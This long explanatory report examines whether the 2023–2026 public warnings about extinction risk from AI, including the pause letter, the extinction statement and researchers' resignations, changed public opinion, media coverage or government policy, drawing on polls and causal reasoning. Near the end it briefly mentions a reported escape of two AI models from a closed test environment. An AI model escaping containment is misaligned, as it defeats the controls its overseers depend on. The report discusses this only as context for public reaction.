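# Did the public statements on extinction risk from AI change opinion and policy?

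## The statements, and what would count as an effect

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could end human life. The worry mostly concerns future systems more capable than people. Developers might fail to give such a system the goals they intended and then be unable to stop it, or someone might use one to kill on a vast scale. Some AI researchers took the idea seriously before most of the public had heard of it. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

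Since 2023, scientists, company leaders and campaigners have warned the public about extinction risk from AI in short statements, usually signed by well-known people. Governments have since held summits on AI safety, and pollsters now routinely ask about extinction. How much of this the statements caused is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which statement is meant and partly on what counts as an effect.

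### Four warnings

The first statement was the pause letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The institute soon clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or for the withdrawal of systems already on the market. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and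 the total now stands above 31,000.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made the news because of who signed it. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release.

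The Center for AI Safety's stated aims for its *Statement on AI Risk* were modest. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge, a term from game theory, means here that each expert worries, knows that the others worry, and knows that the others know this too. The statement could achieve these aims without changing any law.

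The Future of Life Institute published the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The online copy of the release now bears a date in March 2026, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirm the October date. AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, among them Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety soon reported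 over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute now lists about 134,000. Members of the public can add their names, so these totals show how many supporters the campaign has reached, not how many people it persuaded.

Nobody organised the September 2026 warnings. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10 percent. According to Nolan, Marks said he spoke for himself and not for the company. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed within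 two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks each posted a personal declaration of belief, with no agreed text or shared demand. Their posts are separate from *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement from July 2026 in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. That request did not mention extinction.

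The statements mention different dangers, which matters when tracing their effects. The extinction statement of 30 May mentions extinction explicitly, and the September 2026 warnings are almost entirely about it. The main text of the pause letter never uses the word. Its signatories wrote of losing control of civilization and of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but they gave equal space to propaganda and lost jobs. The demand in the superintelligence statement mentions no danger, but the organisers published it with an introductory paragraph and a press release that both mention extinction at the end of a list that begins with economic harm. A rise in worry about AI and jobs could therefore be partly due to the pause letter and have very little to do with the extinction statement.

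The statements also differ in how easily their demands can be checked. Anyone can check whether laboratories stopped training for six months, or whether a government has prohibited superintelligence. The extinction statement's call for "a global priority" is so vague that no government can clearly comply or refuse, so its admirers can credit it with almost any AI policy that came later.

### A calendar of 2022 and 2023

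Most of the argument over cause and effect concerns eleven crowded months.

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI launches ChatGPT, the date that Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* gives.
- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI releases GPT-4. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, reported it that afternoon.
- **29 March 2023.** The pause letter reaches the public. The letter's own page carries the date 22 March, but press coverage began on the 29th, which is also the day on which Bengio co-signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
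- **1 May 2023.** Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, confirms that he has left Google. He did so, he wrote in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces, to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.
- **16 May 2023.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to a Senate subcommittee. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).
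- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **7 June 2023.** The British government announces, in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that it will hold a summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- **24 August 2023.** The government names the place and the days, in the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.
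- **30 October 2023.** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. The official text, printed on 1 November, is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- **1–2 November 2023.** Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park.

The pause letter came fifteen days after GPT-4, and the extinction statement came two weeks after Altman's testimony and eight days before the summit announcement. Each statement was soon followed by an event it could have caused, but it also came just after another event that could equally well have been the cause.

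### What would count as an effect

A statement has had an effect if the world now differs from how it would have been without the statement. That alternative is called the counterfactual. For the British summit, the question is whether Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, would still have announced a summit in June 2023 if nobody had written the extinction statement. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every answer rests on indirect evidence.

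The main problem with such evidence is confounding, which occurs when something else that happened around the same time could have produced the same change. Suppose a pollster asks about AI in February 2023 and again in April, and finds more worry the second time. The pause letter came out between the two polls, but so did GPT-4, and people were trying ChatGPT for themselves throughout. Comparing the two polls cannot show how much each contributed to the change. This problem affects the whole period, because the ChatGPT surge, the general rise in attention to AI after November 2022, began before any of the four warnings appeared.

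With those cautions in place, "effect" can still mean four different things.

**More people worry.** Poll results on worry depend heavily on whether the question is prompted. "How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction?" is prompted, because it names the danger and the respondent has only to agree. "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" is unprompted, so extinction counts only if the respondent thinks of it. A country could score high on the first question and close to zero on the second in the same week. Wording also affects experts' answers. Nolan reports that the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5 percent to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The narrower question should have drawn the lower number, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might do such harm.

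Some claims of this kind can be ruled out because the polls they rely on were taken before the statements were released. When the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the superintelligence statement in which, as Hardin reports, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Campaigners can fairly cite these polls as evidence that the public already agreed with them, but not as evidence that the statements changed opinion.

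To find out whether a message changes people's opinions, researchers have to show it to them. In a pre/post study, they might ask 500 people to rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, have them read the extinction statement, and ask again. The average might rise from 4 to 5 because of the statement, because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or because they thought harder the second time. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

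A survey experiment deals with much of this. Researchers might, for example, randomly assign half of 1,000 people to read the statement, then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should be similar on average in age, politics and how much AI news they have seen. If 46 percent of those who read the statement and 40 percent of the others say they are worried, the best estimate of the statement's effect is six percentage points.

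A statement that raises worry by six points in an experiment need not raise national worry by as much. If one adult in ten reads the statement and nobody else is affected, national worry rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it would miss a change that small. This estimate is crude, since people also hear warnings second-hand from headlines and friends, and a change of mind may fade within weeks. But it explains how a message can affect those who read it without a detectable change in the polls.

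**More people rank the issue high.** This would be a rise in salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with the others they care about or vote on. Someone who tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI, but chooses her candidate based on housing costs, has a real worry with low salience. Politicians have reason to watch salience more closely than worry, because they lose no votes by ignoring a worry that doesn't affect how people vote.

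**More coverage** is the easiest of the four effects to establish in the short run. Roose's article of 30 May 2023 reports the extinction statement and could not have existed in that form without it. It is harder to establish whether editors kept covering extinction once the story was old, and whether they would have covered it anyway because of Hinton's resignation or the next powerful model. More coverage also doesn't necessarily mean more agreement, since articles attacking the signatories count as much as articles praising them.

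**A government takes a decision that it would not otherwise have taken.** This is the strongest claim and the hardest to prove. People often try to prove it by quoting a government's references to the statements. The best example is the summit announcement of 7 June 2023, in which the UK Government wrote that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This clearly refers to the statement published eight days earlier.

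But the same announcement also mentions several other developments, any of which might have led to a summit without help from the Center for AI Safety. Sunak had discussed AI with the other leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, at their Hiroshima summit in May. That month he had also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Britain had already launched an expert taskforce on safe AI with £100 million in funding, and officials presented the AI summit as building on work at the G7 and the OECD.

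The quotation is weak evidence that the statement changed Sunak's mind, because leaders also quote things that support what they have already decided. A prime minister who settled on a summit in early May would have had every reason to cite a new warning from famous scientists in June, because it made his plan look timely and had no downside for him. The quotation is therefore about as likely whether or not the statement influenced him. It does establish that Sunak's office knew of the statement and thought it useful, which is a necessary but small part of the case that it had an effect.

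Process tracing gives better evidence about a single decision. It means checking whether dates, documents and participants' accounts match what we would expect if a causal claim were true. If the statement brought about the summit, there should be little sign of a plan before 30 May and some record of officials proposing a summit because of the statement. A planning paper dated mid-May would count heavily against the claim. The statement could still have had a smaller effect, such as bringing forward a summit that was going to happen anyway or moving the most extreme risks up its agenda.

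## Four views of what the statements achieved

Nobody seriously disputes that the statements made news, but there are four views of what they achieved. The organisers believe that they made extinction risk a respectable subject and so prompted governments to act. An obvious objection is that ChatGPT had already started these changes. Some critics agree that the statements had a large effect but think it was harmful. Some campaigners who share the organisers' fears have concluded that the public heard the warning and broadly agreed with it but did nothing.

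### The organisers' case

Max Tegmark, who helped lead the pause letter, said six months later that his main goal had been "to legitimize" anxiety about AI, and that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He thought many people had "pent up anxiety" but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, that he had wanted "to move the Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

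On this view, the statements made it easier for people to speak about extinction risk, and they could do so without persuading those people of anything new. Suppose a senator's aide privately fears that AI could end very badly, but expects colleagues to laugh if she says so. She risks much less by repeating a public warning that Bengio and Hinton have signed. A reporter can also ask a minister about extinction without looking foolish, and the minister then needs an answer.

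As evidence, Tegmark pointed to Senate hearings, to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject, and to opinion polls, which he said had changed after the letter. But the only poll he mentioned was a recent one in which Americans favoured some kind of pause, and a single poll can't show that opinion changed.

The Center for AI Safety had the same ambition for the extinction statement. On the day of release, the organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". In its review of the year that December, the Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that the statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window" and had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK".

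The review supports this with three reactions. Rishi Sunak responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the whole statement in her State of the Union address that September. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the statement, she answered that AI is a powerful technology whose risks "we must first mitigate". Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence than Jean-Pierre's answer. The statement certainly changed the speech, though not necessarily von der Leyen's policy, whereas any press secretary might have said what Jean-Pierre did about AI that year.

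The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from June 2023, gives more weight to the change at the White House. A few months earlier, the organisers wrote, Jean-Pierre had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, and now a federal research plan called for work on existential risk. But the newsletter came out within weeks of the statement, and federal agencies usually take months to draft such plans, so the plan is better evidence that officials were already working on the issue than that the statement prompted them to.

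Some outside observers also gave the campaigners credit. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the pause letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Axios listed what had happened since: voters had become worried, technology companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. The organisers did not regard all of this as success. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

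The organisers are also more careful about policy than their admirers sometimes are. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* credits the letter with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI", which is a claim about public discussion. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, reviewed the year that followed and named Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act, but he did not write that the letter had caused any of them. Tegmark conceded in September 2023 that America still had "no meaningful regulation". The organisers' strongest claim is that they changed what people could say, and they mostly leave readers to infer that this changed what governments did.

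It is also unclear what became respectable. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, but the headlines surprised him. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he does not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". If many signatories read it his way, the public came to think that famous experts shared a belief that some of them did not hold. The common knowledge that the organisers wanted to create would then be partly false, though the statement would be no less influential, since the headlines reached far more people than Schneier's blog did.

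### The objection that ChatGPT had already done it

One objection is that the statements benefited from interest in AI that was already growing because of ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser see what AI could do. Editors wanted stories about AI, voters had opinions about it, and ministers needed a position on it. On this view, all of them would have turned to AI safety within the year even if no one had signed a statement.

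The dates give this some support. In Techdirt's *2023* (2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of the statements, put the turning point in that year's alarm in February, before either of the year's statements, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The story became known for the chatbot's attempt to break up his marriage, and Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

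In Britain, Sunak's meeting with the heads of AI companies also came before the extinction statement. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates it to 24 May, six days earlier, and the joint account of the meeting lists existential threats among the risks discussed.

The organisers' words also support the objection. If people were already full of pent-up anxiety, as Tegmark said, the letter released a worry that something else had produced. Aguirre wrote that the letter "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern", which describes a symptom of that concern at least as well as a cause. When the European Parliament adopted the AI Act, a year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) credited "years of dedication and hard work".

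But according to Weiss-Blatt, the early coverage of ChatGPT was about copyright and students cheating on their essays. Someone still had to connect ChatGPT to human extinction. The objection is therefore much stronger for AI policy in general than for attention to extinction. A government that had never heard of either statement might well have regulated deepfakes in 2023, but it is less obvious that it would have called a summit about losing control of advanced AI.

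Even this reply doesn't show that the signed statements made the connection. In the weeks around the pause letter, as Weiss-Blatt described in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, the New York Times ran an essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin warning that AI could "master us", and Time published a call by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to shut down advanced AI. Hinton left Google a month later. All of these people would still have been around in 2023 without the two statements, and most were eager to talk to reporters, so the right comparison is with a year that had slightly fewer warnings.

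### The case that they did harm

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were appalled by the pause letter, which cited their well-known paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In the paper, they had warned about harms from large language models, which they compared to parrots because the models string words together without understanding them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter promoted a story about AI that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

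The four published a joint reply on 31 March 2023, and Axbom (2023) reproduced its central passage. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They also wrote that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to believe that chatbots have minds. People then trust chatbots too much, and when one does damage they blame it instead of the company that built it. The four argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices in the summary at the head of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

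Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, made the political version of the argument. In remarks that the institute reposted, she said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The present problems she had in mind were the market power of Google and Microsoft, job losses among creative workers, and companies exaggerating what their products can do. She reasons that legislators and regulators have limited time, so a company facing an investigation this year benefits greatly if they focus on a danger ten years away. In another interview that the institute reposted, she said that leaders like Sam Altman "position accountability right out into the future".

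Critics made the same charge more harshly against the extinction statement because company chiefs had signed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. That August, Bender and Alex Hanna contrasted wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography with what they called "glorified press releases about existential risks" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

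In an April 2023 essay, Weiss-Blatt argued that when AI companies warn that their products might kill everyone, the warnings serve as marketing. Her reasoning was that a system that could end the world must be extraordinarily capable, and that investors and talented recruits want to be involved with such a system. She borrowed the idea from an earlier argument about Facebook, whose critics arguably helped its sales pitch to advertisers by insisting that it could persuade anyone of anything.

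Weiss-Blatt agrees with AI Now that the statements did harm, but she fears that they led to too much regulation of everyone, while Myers West fears that they led to too little regulation of today's companies. Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2023 that a movement with half a billion dollars from effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they will do the most good, "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation". A year later, in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), she went further than the organisers had in describing their own influence: "They didn't shift the Overton window; they shattered it." She argued that a backlash followed, in which California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that groups in the movement had supported, the AI Act's lead author said that its bar might be too high, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen.

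The two complaints are compatible if the statements led to regulation aimed at imaginary systems instead of real ones. But if the warnings led to licensing schemes and liability bills that much of the industry fought, it is hard to argue that they also served the leading companies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, worried about a third kind of damage. He told Axios that the pause letter "hurts the cause" because its organisers had implied that they alone cared about humanity, and so had lost credibility with the AI developers whose help they would need.

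Volunteers who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures replied in Time to its critics. They pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. This is a fair answer to the charge that the statement was a company ploy, but not to the charge that it helped companies, because an academic's sincere signature could help them as much as a chief executive's. The volunteers also rejected the claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms.

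More recent critics have softened the charge. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making, wrote in a 2025 position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only when ideas like superintelligence get "outsized attention". This objection is easier to test than the original accusation because it concerns how attention is divided and does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

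### The case that people agree and do nothing

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and their co-authors say the extinction statement was apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention. But they see "little strong evidence" that such warnings have made the public more interested in regulating AI. Their doubts can't be put down to hostility, because they want governments to reduce the catastrophic risks of AI.

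This matters to Trippenbach and colleagues because they think that lobbyists and officials settle an issue among themselves when voters rank it low, and that in the United States the technology lobby is strong and the administration is friendly to it. In their view, only a rise in salience would create what they call "policy demand", and they believe extinction is the wrong subject for raising it, for three psychological reasons.

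1. People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a body of psychological research on how people cope with knowing that they will die, such reminders make people defensive, and they play down or reject the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that comes to more than nine quintillion grains on the last. Few people guess anything close. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels like fiction.
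3. People remember and engage with what relates to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most people have feared for a job or a child.

They recommend talking about jobs and children, and they ran a message test to compare these themes with extinction.

Much of the psychology comes from other subjects, including cancer care and advertising, and may not carry over to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also raise a counterexample to their own view. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected both opinion and policy, although its subject was mass death. They answer that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is plausible, but it weakens their argument. If people will mobilise against annihilation once they can picture it, fear of death is not the main obstacle, and a vivid enough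 warning about AI might still work.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, reached a similar conclusion from polling American voters. In the magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), he and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger "stays theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain did not discuss the signed statements, but if he is right about why AI matters so little to voters, another letter with better signatures would not help much.

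Pollsters can test Jain's explanation against the argument about mortality. If people defend themselves against thoughts of death, they should deny that AI might kill them. On Jain's account, they readily accept that it might and then think about something else.

Jain also thinks opinion could change very fast. He compared AI to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worried that for AI the equivalent would be a crisis. The organisers could therefore argue that the statements may still have an effect, since years of warnings might shape how people interpret a disaster. That argument is hard to test beforehand, and Jain himself said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

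Some of the harshest critics of the statements give similar advice. A campaigner whose remarks the AI Now Institute reposted said that AI has to resonate as an issue "affecting people's material lives". In a later post that Reletter lists, Weiss-Blatt wrote that extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". Her position is consistent if the statements influenced editors and politicians directly, without first persuading voters.

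### Where they part

Few of these people have committed themselves to predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to the same questions.

| | Organisers | ChatGPT objection | Critics who see harm | Campaigners who doubt extinction messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did worry about extinction rise after the statements? | Yes, beyond the general rise in worry about AI | Only as part of the general rise | Perhaps, but politicians and editors moved more | Perhaps, when pollsters name the danger |
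| Do people who worry treat it as a priority? | More of them should over time | Only if AI as a whole becomes one | They need not, because the pressure comes from elites | No, until AI touches their own lives |
| Does a warning change minds in an experiment? | Yes, or at least it makes people readier to speak | It may, but too few people saw one to matter | Yes, and concern for present harms falls | Less than a message about jobs or children |
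| What happened to news coverage? | Extinction became a normal subject and stayed one | It followed new products | Extinction crowded out present harms | Spikes that led to no action |
| What did governments do? | They changed plans because of the statements | They carried out plans they already had | They looked to future systems and went easy on today's companies, or overregulated and met a backlash | They made speeches and passed few binding laws |
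| Would it have happened anyway? | No | Yes | Not the focus on extinction | There was little to explain |

Some of these answers distinguish between the views better than others. An experiment in which a warning raises worry would support the organisers' view, but it would not count against the view that credits ChatGPT, because a warning could worry the people who read it without having changed opinion across the country. An experiment in which nothing changed would not refute Tegmark either. He wanted people to feel safe saying aloud what they already thought, and people filling in an anonymous questionnaire already feel fairly safe. His claim is easier to test by comparing what politicians and journalists said in public before and after the statements.

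The views can also be right about different people. A statement might influence a few hundred officials and editors without changing voters' opinions. The organisers would then be largely right about governments, and Trippenbach and colleagues would be right about voters.

All four arguments are based on the events of 2023 or the years just after, but the September 2026 warnings came in very different conditions. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from leading AI laboratories since 2023, and judged that the earlier ones had not had the same effect. The launch of ChatGPT, nearly four years earlier, can hardly explain the difference. Other events might, such as the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a closed test environment before the employees' statement in July 2026.

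Evidence about opinion and policy cannot settle whether attention to extinction is a distraction, because that depends on whether the danger is real. Suppose researchers proved that the extinction statement had moved ten hours of Senate hearings from facial recognition to the control of advanced AI. Myers West would consider those hours lost, while Tegmark would think ten hours too few.

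## Did concern about extinction rise after the statements?

If the statements changed public opinion, polls taken after their release should show more worry about extinction than polls taken before. Two periods allow a test. In 2023 the pause letter and the extinction statement came out nine weeks apart, and in September 2026 several people who build AI said publicly that it might kill everyone. Ideally, one pollster would have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after a warning. Such pairs are rare, and most of the well-known numbers come from single polls taken when the warning was already in the news.

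### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2025

The longest series of polls on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the total was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 36 percent by December 2024 and was 37 percent in March 2025. By late June it was back at 43 percent (YouGov, 2025).

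| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Most recent of the four warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Pause letter, five days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Extinction statement, nearly six months earlier |
| December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Extinction statement, a year and a half earlier |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | Extinction statement, nearly two years earlier |
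| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Extinction statement, just over two years earlier |

The series starts too late to show whether the pause letter raised concern. Concern could have risen from 35 percent in mid-March 2023 to 46 percent, or been 46 percent all along, and the table would look the same. Max Tegmark's remark that opinion polls changed after the letter may be true, but these numbers aren't evidence for it.

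They are more useful for the extinction statement, which, like Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, came between the first two readings. By the second reading, slightly fewer Americans were concerned than in April. The share who were not at all concerned grew from 17 to 23 percent, while the share who were unsure shrank from 13 to 11 percent. Some people seem to have decided during those months that they were not worried.

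The extinction statement could still have raised concern in June, with the effect gone by November. Or concern might have been falling anyway as people got used to ChatGPT, and the statement might have slowed the fall. But a large and lasting increase is hard to reconcile with a series that fell for a year and a half.

The wording of the previous question may also have inflated the first reading. Just before asking about extinction, YouGov asked people whether they supported a pause in some kinds of AI development, and told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted one because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Even people who had missed the pause letter therefore saw its main warning just before rating their own concern. If this raised the April figure, concern later fell by less than the figures suggest.

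In response to feedback on the first poll, YouGov ran a second on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. YouGov moved the pause question after the extinction question, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 percent did. The total was again 46 percent. The order of the questions evidently made little difference, but the new questionnaire had its own slant because it began by asking how likely humanity was to die out within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years.

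The second April poll also gives good reason not to take the 46 percent literally. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and only 43 percent were concerned. The narrower question got the higher number, as it did with the experts in the AI Impacts survey. People become more concerned when a pollster gives them something specific to picture. They also use the word "concerned" loosely. In answer to other questions, 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and 66 percent said the same of nuclear weapons.

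Rethink Priorities, a research group that ran its own polls on AI that spring, saw another ambiguity. It wrote that someone asked how "concerned" they are about extinction could be rating how probable it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

All this makes the level of concern hard to interpret, but it affects the trend less. If the wording adds ten points to every poll result, the differences between the results stay the same. The polls are not perfectly matched, though. YouGov sampled all adults in April 2023 but only adult citizens in June 2025, and the 2025 question came from a longer survey that also asked people how worried they were about deepfakes, lost creativity and dependence on technology.

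### Could the falls be luck?

Two polls can differ even when nobody has changed their mind, because each reaches different people. The standard error of the difference measures how large a gap chance typically produces. For two simple random samples, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the formula is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is the share who are concerned in each poll and n is the number of people in it. For April and November 2023 this gives √(0.46 × 0.54/20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,989), or about 1.2 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the smaller November sample. The fall of three points is about two and a half times the standard error, and luck alone would produce a gap that big roughly once in a hundred tries. From November 2023 to December 2024 the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the fall of seven points is almost four times as large.

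On that arithmetic both falls look real. But YouGov does not take simple random samples, and this weakens both results.

Weighting is one reason. If a sample contains half as many young men as it should, the pollster counts each of them twice. That corrects the balance but makes the result depend heavily on a few people, so it is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. For one of its surveys on AI, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults and calculated a "design effect" of 1.67, which means that the weighted survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,320/1.67, or roughly 790 people. Weighting increased the margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.48. YouGov's surveys lose precision in a similar way. CBS News (2026) gave a margin of 2.7 points for a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, where the formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2.

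A design effect of 1.67 multiplies the standard error by its square root, about 1.3. This raises the standard error for the first fall from 1.2 points to 1.5, so the three-point fall is twice its standard error, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the second fall is stronger, at three times its standard error.

Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because each total is the sum of two rounded shares. Before rounding, the fall between April and November 2023 could have been anywhere from one to five percentage points.

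The other problem, which the margin of error doesn't cover, is that YouGov recruits its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to take surveys. YouGov matches and weights them by age, sex, race, education and politics, but people with the same profile can differ in how much they care about technology. In its second April poll, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. If one sample had ten percentage points more frequent users of AI than another, and ten points fewer people who never used it, measured concern would differ by 0.1 × (63 − 37) = 2.6 points even if nobody had changed their mind. That difference is nearly as large as the first fall. The second fall would require a difference of 27 points in the mix, which is hard to believe.

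It is unclear whether concern about extinction dipped during 2023, but it very probably fell during 2024, even though Americans were hearing more about AI. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33 percent in the summer of 2023 to 40 percent a year later, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

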